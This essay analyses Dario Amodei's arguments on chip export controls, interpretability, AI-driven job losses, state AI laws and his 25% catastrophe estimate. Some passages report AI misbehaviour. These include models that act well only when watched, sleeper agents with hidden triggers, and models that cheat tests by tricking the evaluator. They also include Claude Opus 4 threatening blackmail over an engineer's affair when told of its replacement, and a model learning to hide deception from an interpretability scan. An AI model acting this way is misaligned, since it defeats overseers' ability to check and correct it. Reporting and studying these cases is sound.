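In February 2025 Jordan Schneider, of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, interviewed Amodei and raised the worry that talk of beating China makes the race more reckless. Amodei replied that a race is reckless when it is close. If the two countries were level, each would feel forced to press on, whereas a country with a comfortable lead could take time over safety. In the same interview he said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested at withholding information useful for biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet.

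In April, Amodei explicitly linked export controls to interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay mostly about research into what happens inside AI models. He described the controls as a way to create a "security buffer". Democracies with a clear lead could "spend" part of it on making interpretability work before building truly powerful AI. He thought well-enforced controls could produce a lead of one or two years, which might decide whether researchers could reliably examine a model's inner workings in time. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

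The argument has four premises:

1. A race between equals is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because neither side can afford to slow down.
2. Access to advanced chips decides whether the two sides are equal.
3. Export controls can keep China short of chips for long enough to preserve a lead.
4. The democracies will spend some of that lead on safety.

In this argument, national advantage is a means of avoiding catastrophe. The policy therefore appeals both to people who worry about China and to people who worry about AI, and either group could easily accept without scrutiny the steps in the argument that interest it less.

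### Whether a leader would slow down

There is good reason to think parity with China is dangerous. As Amodei told the Council, a democracy can pass laws that restrain all of its companies at once, but no authority can restrain both the United States and China. A large enough American lead would turn the international race into a domestic one, which a legislature can regulate.

But a lead also affects the country that is behind. If Beijing expects to be permanently inferior, it may try harder or, as Katzke and Futerman warned, consider sabotage. The leader also has a reason to hurry besides fear of being overtaken. Amodei wrote in his January essay that an early lead in AI might become a lasting one as the systems help to build their successors. A country can't use the same months both to extend its lead and to slow down. In April he wrote of using only "a portion" of the lead, so he may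 have imagined one long enough for both. Whether it can be that long depends on how much time an advantage in chips provides.

### The size of the lead

The best evidence on America's lead in AI comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

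The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found something similar when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sit different papers. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitted to many models and tasks at once, the formula gives each model a single score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model the center had tested, came out about eight months behind the American frontier.

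DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months, not eight. Part of the difference came from tests with questions developers could not have seen. In one, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the center's scale, the eight-month gap meant that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task.

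Other observers see the gap closing. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, just after its release, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. Kimi K3 also did much worse on hacking tests than its general ranking would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

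The law professor Gilad Abiri went further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He wrote that the performance gap had fallen from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and that AI leads vanish too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. Percentages can mislead here because scores on any test bunch together as everyone nears the top. Measured in time, the gap has hardly moved since Amodei put it at 7 to 10 months in January 2025. Still, a steady lead of seven or eight months is shorter than the one or two years Amodei hoped for.

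It is odd, at first sight, that the lead is so short when the difference in computing power is so large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The growth rates that Amodei gave the Council suggest an explanation. Suppose that spending grows *g*-fold a year and that better methods make each dollar go *e* times further. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's resources, uses equally good methods and grows at the same pace, it will reach the leader's present position after

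t = ln R / ln(g × e)

years. With a tenfold disadvantage (R = 10), tenfold growth in spending and a fourfold gain in efficiency, *t* is 0.62 years, or seven and a half months.

The close match with the measured gap is partly luck. Budgets vary among companies, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, which would shorten the lag. But the formula shows that an advantage in chips gives only a short lead when progress is fast. At the same growth rates, a one-year lead requires 40 times the follower's resources, and a two-year lead requires 1,600 times. If spending only tripled each year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of 11 months.

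So chips matter a great deal, as Amodei said, but a democracy would need an overwhelming advantage in them to get the buffer he described. Such an advantage is possible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. By the same formula, a hundredfold advantage would give a lead of about 15 months. This would apply only if Chinese companies relied almost entirely on domestic chips, which they currently do not.

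### Smuggling, rented chips and changes of policy

Amodei thought smuggling would matter less as AI grew. He told the Council that some of DeepSeek's chips had come in illegally, but that frontier companies were heading for millions of chips, and "it's very hard for that to be smuggled". The known figures give him some support. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At around $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, which is enough for a large training run but far short of millions. It is also far more than Nvidia used to suggest. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a false pregnancy bump and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales".

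Renting is harder to stop, because the chips never have to enter China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Senators of both parties pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on smuggling and on sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

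Washington also loosened the controls. Amodei had strongly supported the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and required datacentres in the middle tier to show that they were not fronts for China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the administration also began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the newest model. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Well-enforced controls of the kind Amodei wanted have therefore never been properly tried, so the size of today's gap can neither prove nor refute his claim about them.

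### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks that export controls harm the United States. In May 2025, Semafor reported that he had called them "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to advance faster. He argues that selling American chips to China, where about half of the world's AI researchers are, keeps developers there dependent on American technology. Blocking those sales, in his view, gives Huawei a protected home market in which it can grow until it competes with Nvidia everywhere else. Fortune (2025) quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero by October 2025.

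Huang has not changed his mind since. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told Congress in December that he accepted some limits for the sake of security, but that within those limits America is stronger when its companies compete. This argument has official support in the Trump administration, and a similar one appears in Chinese state media. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) warns in its headline that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, though a Chinese state newspaper would have good reason to discourage that pressure even if the warning were false.

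In 2025, Amodei conceded to the Council that the controls might well be stimulating China's chip industry. But he put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia, expected the gap to take 10 or 20 years to close, and thought the next ten years would determine who dominated AI. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave the company's view in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, describing hardware as America's advantage "for the next several years".

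Amodei and Huang therefore disagree less about what controls do than about when the decisive period comes. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s will be too late to affect who builds it first. If AI develops slowly, like most technologies, Huang's worry about losing a market and creating a rival is much better founded. Huawei's tiny share of output after four years of controls suggests that they have stimulated Chinese chipmaking only modestly so far. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's limited production partly to the controls, which block its most important ways of expanding.

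Both men also have money at stake. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Amodei still thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Nvidia itself stopped shipping the H200 and some other chips to China in November, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement.

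Export controls can slow the training of a future Chinese model, but as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, they can't stop a laboratory from publishing the weights of one it has already trained. Neither side dwells on this further limit. Weights are the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who has them can run it and strip out its safeguards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish, did not refuse to attempt attacks and completed the whole simulated break-in in one try out of ten. An American lead may give researchers time to understand their own models, but it gives defenders against misuse only a few months before similar abilities are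 available to download.

### Who would spend the lead

Amodei himself doubted the last premise. In a footnote to the April essay, he wrote that he was "quite skeptical that any slowdown to address risk is possible", even among companies in democratic countries, because AI was worth so much money. He compared trying to slow it down to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", but that no such evidence existed yet and interpretability was the most likely way to find it. This is close to circular, because companies need time to make interpretability work but will probably take that time only if interpretability has already shown them something frightening.

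An eight-month American lead over China gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is two weeks behind. In October 2026 models from the two companies tied for first on Epoch AI's index, as Mantell and Stewart reported, and Google's latest model was close behind. None of the three could have paused for half a year without falling behind the others. Only a law or agreement that bound all of them would let them use the national lead to make time for safety research.

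Amodei was not asking for such a law in 2025. In his April essay, he proposed that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, but said it was too early to require any particular test of a model's inner workings. Meanwhile, the contest with China was making stricter laws harder to pass. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win, and found it among officials and companies in the United States and China. He is criticizing deregulation, and his argument is compatible with support for chip controls. But his account shows why the buffer argument is politically fragile. Politicians who accept that America must stay ahead may conclude that it should not slow down for anything, including the safety work that the lead was supposed to allow time for.

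### What Amodei and Anthropic did

In a statement on 11 February 2025, Amodei called the AI summit in Paris, where Vance spoke, a "missed opportunity". He wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI and governments to give far more attention to the supply of chips. He also wanted more discussion of misuse by terrorists, AI systems acting autonomously and the disruption that AI would bring to work. He raised both kinds of danger in the statement but did not yet present the lead as a way to gain time.

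In September 2025, Anthropic also extended its ban on customers in China to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it did not serve. Chinese companies had been able to get around the old rule through subsidiaries abroad. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason, including the risk that such customers would use its models to help their parent companies build rival ones. The policy therefore also protected its commercial position.

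Amodei was more permissive about money from the Gulf monarchies. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

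In the memo, Amodei distinguished between capital and computing power. He still opposed large AI datacentres in the Gulf, because a government can seize a datacentre, whereas a shareholder with a small stake and no vote controls very little. The distinction is reasonable and fits his view that chips decide the contest. He conceded, though, that investors who might contribute to future rounds would gain some influence over the company.

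He also wrote that he would have preferred no AI company to take this money. Once others had, Anthropic could not refuse it alone without falling behind. The competitive pressure he had described in his April footnote had led the company to abandon a restraint he believed in. Pausing work on a frontier model for safety would be a much greater sacrifice than turning down one group of investors.

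## April to August 2025: Warnings about opaque models and lost jobs

Amodei wanted to use any time that export controls might gain mainly for interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he called developers' ignorance of how their own systems work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He thought many of the dangers of AI came from this ignorance and would be much easier to deal with if researchers could see inside the models.

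### Why good behaviour proves little

Developers usually check a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This is a poor way to detect deception, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it thought they were watching. Amodei compared this method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

Developers couldn't demonstrate deception either. Experimenters had got models to lie by training them in somewhat artificial ways, and some models had cheated on tests, but nobody had caught one scheming for power in ordinary use. That left a theoretical argument that training might reward deceit. Some people found this argument thoroughly convincing and others found it laughable. Amodei sympathised with both reactions and thought the lack of evidence might explain why the debate had become so polarised.

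He saw similar problems with misuse. Companies put filters on their models, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the filters, and a company learns of each one only when somebody discovers it. A company that could inspect the information in its model, and the process that leads to a refusal, might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

### Features, circuits and an "MRI for AI"

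At any moment, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, the activations of its artificial neurons. Early researchers found that some neurons in image models stood for one recognisable thing, such as a car or a wheel. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

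Anthropic and others got past it with the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. In its basic version it turns the activations x into a longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

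The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises having many entries of f active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Since only a few entries can be active at a time, many each represent a single concept, which researchers call a feature. One feature in an Anthropic model represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

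A circuit is a group of features that act on one another in steps. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

He wanted to turn these methods into a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, before and after treatment. In a footnote, he warned against training a model directly on the results. If a company penalised a model whenever a deception feature became active, the model might learn to deceive without activating the feature, and the scan would no longer be an independent check.

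There was some practical evidence that this could work. One team at Anthropic had deliberately given a model a flaw, and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei's dates are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he said he would bet strongly on a true MRI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, and he thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the MRI could easily come years after the systems for which it was most needed.

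### Interpretability in late 2026

The field has advanced since then, but it still has nothing like a general check-up for models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with Bengio among its senior advisers, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported real progress in extracting features, finding circuits and altering a model's behaviour. But they found that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to scale to frontier models. They also wrote that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

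The result that best supports Amodei's argument concerns "sleeper agents", models that experimenters train to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appears. Standard tests can miss this behaviour, but researchers have detected it from the models' activations. The result is encouraging, though the experimenters had planted the deception themselves and knew what they were looking for.

The computing power and human labour required are a further obstacle. Methods that use little computing power give only a coarse picture, and tracing circuits in detail can take more than is practical for a frontier model. Some of the labour is being automated. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to have language models label the features in a circuit, which had taken researchers a great deal of time.

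A more basic problem is that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model. Barez and colleagues pointed out that a researcher who finds no deception circuit in the approximation can't conclude that the model has none, since two networks can give the same answers through different internal computations. This matters a lot for an "MRI" because a clean scan is what would persuade a company to release a model.

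Researchers now disagree about what to aim for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recommends following one's curiosity for about two weeks, then finding an objective task to test whether the discovery is true and useful. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Either approach could produce useful tools, but Anthropic looks very unlikely to meet its 2027 goal unless AI speeds up the research enormously.

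### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

On 28 May 2025, a month after the essay, Axios reported Amodei's view that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. This forecast did more than any other to make him known outside the industry. He said that companies and the government had to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. The next day he told CNN that he was speaking up because other AI leaders mostly hadn't. Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment* reports that he also suggested a tax on AI companies, adding that it was "definitely not in my economic interest to say that".

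American unemployment was then a little over 4%. With today's labour force, a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work than now, and 20% would mean nearly 28 million more.

"Could" doesn't specify a probability. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reported that Amodei said in September that the outcome wasn't certain but was "likely enough" to justify a warning. In July he had said there was a 20–25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, and that everyone would then make fun of his warnings. In January 2026 he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, but a few pages later he described them as being "disrupted", which might mean only that the work changes. He didn't repeat the unemployment figure there, though it is the easiest part of the forecast to check.

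### His defence of the forecast

Critics had accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replied by using farming to describe how technology normally affects jobs. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so their productivity and wages rise. Eventually machines do nearly everything and farm work declines, but people move to factories and later to offices. He accepted this account but said he would still "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same path.

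One reason was speed, as models had gone in two years from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He conceded that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop the labour market from recovering.

His more important argument is that AI threatens many kinds of work at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so someone who lost one could normally try another, but AI threatens all three. It would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made the same point to CNN, saying that intelligent machines would probably learn the new jobs faster than people could. If Amodei and Korinek are right, the history of farming is a poor guide, because farm machinery could not do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into.

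Amodei also thought AI was advancing from the bottom of the ability range to the top, for example from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one. It might therefore hurt people of lower intellectual ability in every occupation, and retraining would not help them much. Finally, he expected developers to keep closing the gaps in AI's abilities that usually leave work for people. Image models once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many users thought they always would, but companies usually fix such faults within months.

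Amodei said his forecast of up to five years already allowed for businesses being slow to adopt AI. He expected AI to be capable of most jobs much sooner than that, but thought some companies would take years to use it. He also thought start-ups would help slow companies adopt AI or replace them. He doubted that physical work would stay safe for long, since AI would speed up robotics. He was less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, but noted that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, had found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'.

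The hardest objection for Amodei came from the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Amodei replied that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small cost of dealing with a person might outweigh the gain, and that wages could be very low even if people still had something to offer.

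His point about wages seems like the right test of the theory. An employer has little reason to pay a person more for a task than AI would cost. If a dollar of computing can do a day's office work, the wage for that work will fall towards a dollar a day, except where customers prefer a human being. People can therefore stay employed through comparative advantage but earn too little to live on, unless computing stays scarce and expensive.

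### Economists' objections and the latest data

Most economists who doubt the forecast start from history. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes Goldman Sachs as saying that predictions of technology reducing the need for labour have "a long history but a poor track record". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found a similar consensus in 2023, though it added that the challenge might be bigger this time. In the spring of 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*. Angelo (2026) reported LeCun's view that this revolution is not "qualitatively different" from earlier ones, but that is the point in dispute, and the historical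 record can't settle it.

A better objection is that jobs are bundles of tasks, and the tasks machines can't do limit the gains from automating the rest, as in the "weak links" model of Jones and Tonetti. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, gave the same explanation for the lack of visible damage in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory found no occupation in which Claude handled every task. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contained many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he found weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs, where Amodei predicts the damage will start.

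OpenAI's Sam Altman has also changed his view. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), he said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected more entry-level job losses by then, while Chris Olah of Anthropic still saw a real possibility of displacement on a very large scale.

That same month Fortune (2026) described Amodei as shifting from saying that jobs will disappear to saying that they will change and multiply. He had said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become far more productive. He had used the same numbers in January to describe the stage before machines do nearly everything, so this was less of a retreat than it sounded. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

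The newest figures, published on 4 December 2026, are mixed. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Economists attribute this combination to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. The economy may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, according to *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

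A low unemployment rate can hide trouble for young people, since it leaves out graduates who stop looking for work and go back to university. But a low rate is still hard to reconcile with the start of a climb to 10%. The early end of Amodei's range passed in May 2026 without such a rise, and the evidence so far counts against the faster versions of his forecast. It could still come true, since the late end is May 2030 and unemployment has risen that fast before, from 5% to 10% in under two years around the 2008 financial crisis.

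### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including officials in the Trump administration, feared that differing state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. On 5 June Amodei opposed the ban in an op-ed in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought ten years was far too long to restrict the states because AI could fundamentally change the world within two. Congress also had no national law ready to replace the state rules.

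He proposed instead a national transparency standard that would require developers of the most capable models to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about those risks before a release. To show why this mattered, he described a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced, and the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. He had written in April that artificial experiments of this kind left sceptics unpersuaded, but this one was easier for newspaper readers to grasp than an argument about features and circuits.

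This was Amodei's first open break with the administration's position. His January op-ed had advised Trump on a goal they shared, and his complaint about the Paris summit had not singled out the White House. But his request was milder than in 2023, when he had told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Now he asked only that companies disclose their tests.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it, so it is hard to say how much the op-ed contributed. Later that month, Amodei said that some people in the government were upset with Anthropic over its stance.

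### The quarrel over "doomer"

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who already opposed Amodei on chip sales, attacked him more broadly at a technology fair in Paris on 11 June. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* that Huang said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Huang expected AI to make some jobs obsolete but create many others, because more productive companies hire more people. He also said safe development happens in the open, not "in a dark room". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that the transparency standard he wanted would apply to Anthropic too.

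LeCun, then still at Meta, was even harsher. The Decoder quotes him as calling Amodei a "doomer" who keeps working on human-level AI anyway, which LeCun thought meant Amodei either was dishonest and corrupt or had a "huge superiority complex".

Amodei answered on the *Big Technology Podcast* on 30 July, calling Huang's charge "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said he wanted a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a good practice and its rivals come under pressure to copy it. His main example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stronger testing and safeguards as its models become more capable. He said that after Anthropic published the policy, people at other companies who wanted something similar could point to it when they argued with their leaders.

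Nothing in Amodei's essays or testimony supports Huang's claim that he wanted Anthropic to be the only developer. Huang was right in a narrower sense, because Amodei wanted to deny Chinese companies the chips they needed to compete, and a race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to stay among the few leaders. Huang was himself losing sales because of the export controls that Amodei supported.

Critics also suspected that the warnings were good for business. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told CNN that they were partly reputation management, because Anthropic could later say it had warned people. Amodei said that speaking out put his company at risk, because perhaps $20 trillion of capital was behind faster AI. Speaking out had not done the company much commercial harm by January 2026, when he wrote that its valuation had grown more than sixfold over a year of such advocacy. The warnings could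 still be sincere even if they helped Anthropic, and neither side's motives are much evidence of what AI will do to jobs.

Amodei took the label "doomer" more personally. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. His father's death helped persuade him to switch from theoretical physics to biology, and he later moved into AI because he thought biology had become too complex for human researchers alone. He got angry when supporters of faster AI accused him of not caring about its benefits.

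Amodei also thought the word "doomer" described people who, unlike him, claimed to know that nobody could build powerful AI safely. He dismissed their arguments as "gobbledygook". He saw no evidence that the technology was uncontrollable, and thought developers were getting better at controlling it. But if models advanced by a few years' worth of progress while the methods for controlling them did not improve, he said, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". He was warning people so that a slowdown would not be necessary.

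## September 2025: The estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly

On 17 September 2025, seven weeks after he rejected the label "doomer", Amodei gave the number that people now most often associate with him. He was appearing with Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, at an Axios summit in Washington. When Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom), Amodei answered, "I really hate that term." Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%.

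He named three routes to a bad outcome: models that act on their own, threats to national security, and lost jobs. On the first, Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports him saying that Claude now wrote the vast majority of the code that Anthropic used to support it and design its successor. The article describes newer models that cheat on a test by writing a program to trick the evaluator. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared it was creating a monster, Clark said, "We worry a lot about that." On national security, Axios (2025) reports Amodei's view that chips might be America's only advantage over China in AI. On jobs, he repeated his forecast from May.

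Amodei did not divide the 25% among the three routes or give a date for it. He also did not define "really, really badly", so the phrase might cover both a deep recession and human extinction.

Amodei's January 2026 essay helps explain why he disliked the term. In it, he called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". An outcome with a 25% chance is far from inevitable, but "doom" suggests a fate that people wait for, and he wanted them to try to prevent it.

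### His figures from 2023 to 2026

Amodei had been giving similar numbers for two years. When an interviewer at a conference in Utah in July 2023 asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI, he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He had just told the audience not to "freak out about" existential risk, which he placed at the extreme end of the long-term dangers.

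By October 2023 his range was 10–25%. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quotes him describing the event as something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He probably said this on The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast episode from earlier that month with a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. The range already included both failures of the technology itself and misuse by individuals, organisations and states, according to CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*.

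He gave the range again in June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, shortly after she asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer. The summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) calls the event "civilizational collapse" and reports his argument that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. His essays that year described the likelihood in words rather than numbers.

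| Date | Venue | Likelihood | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fortune conference, Utah | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | No date |
| October 2023 | Podcast | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | No date |
| September 2025 | Axios summit, Washington | 25% | "things go really, really badly" | No date |
| January 2026 | "The Adolescence of Technology" | "a measurable probability" | AI systems turn out misaligned | No date |
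| January 2026 | The same essay | "our odds are good" | Humanity overcomes the risks, if it acts decisively and carefully | No date |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg interview | 10–25% | Civilisational collapse, in the summary's words | No date |
| November 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | "very small" | The risks that remain if people make the right choices | No date |

Amodei had given 25% as the top of his range in October 2023, and by June 2026 he was giving the whole range again. The simplest explanation for the apparent rise between 2023 and 2025 is that he has held one rough belief throughout and rounds it differently on different occasions.

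The event Amodei was estimating changed more than the number did. In 2023 he spoke of a catastrophe for civilisation, while in 2025 he included jobs, and mass unemployment would be terrible without being a catastrophe on that scale. A remark on a conference stage is probably too little evidence that he had become less worried about the original dangers, though that would follow if he had widened the event and kept the same probability. He may have meant only unemployment severe enough to make a society collapse.

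It is a little odd that Amodei's estimate has stayed so steady. In his January essay, he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A nearer danger isn't necessarily a more likely one, but in 2023 there was a fair chance that nobody would build powerful AI for decades, and that chance has since shrunk a lot. Other things being equal, his estimate should have gone up. Either he thinks better safety work has made up the difference, or his estimate was always conditional on powerful AI arriving.

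The 75% gives some support to the second reading, because the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for a future in which AI disappoints. Yet in July 2025 Amodei had put a 20–25% chance on models ceasing to improve within two years. (This is easily confused with his 25% chance of disaster, because the numbers are so close and he gave them within weeks of each other.) If the 25% applies only when progress continues, the overall chance of disaster is 25% of the remaining 75–80%, or about 19–20%. A stall might only postpone the danger, so the gap between the two readings is probably smaller. For other people's p(doom) estimates, the gap can be very large. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50%, but only on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence.

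### Why 25% is not an estimate of extinction

A large total can come from several smaller risks, most of which would leave people alive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of Amodei's three routes had a 9% chance of ending very badly and that the three were independent. The chance of escaping all of them would be 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, so the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25

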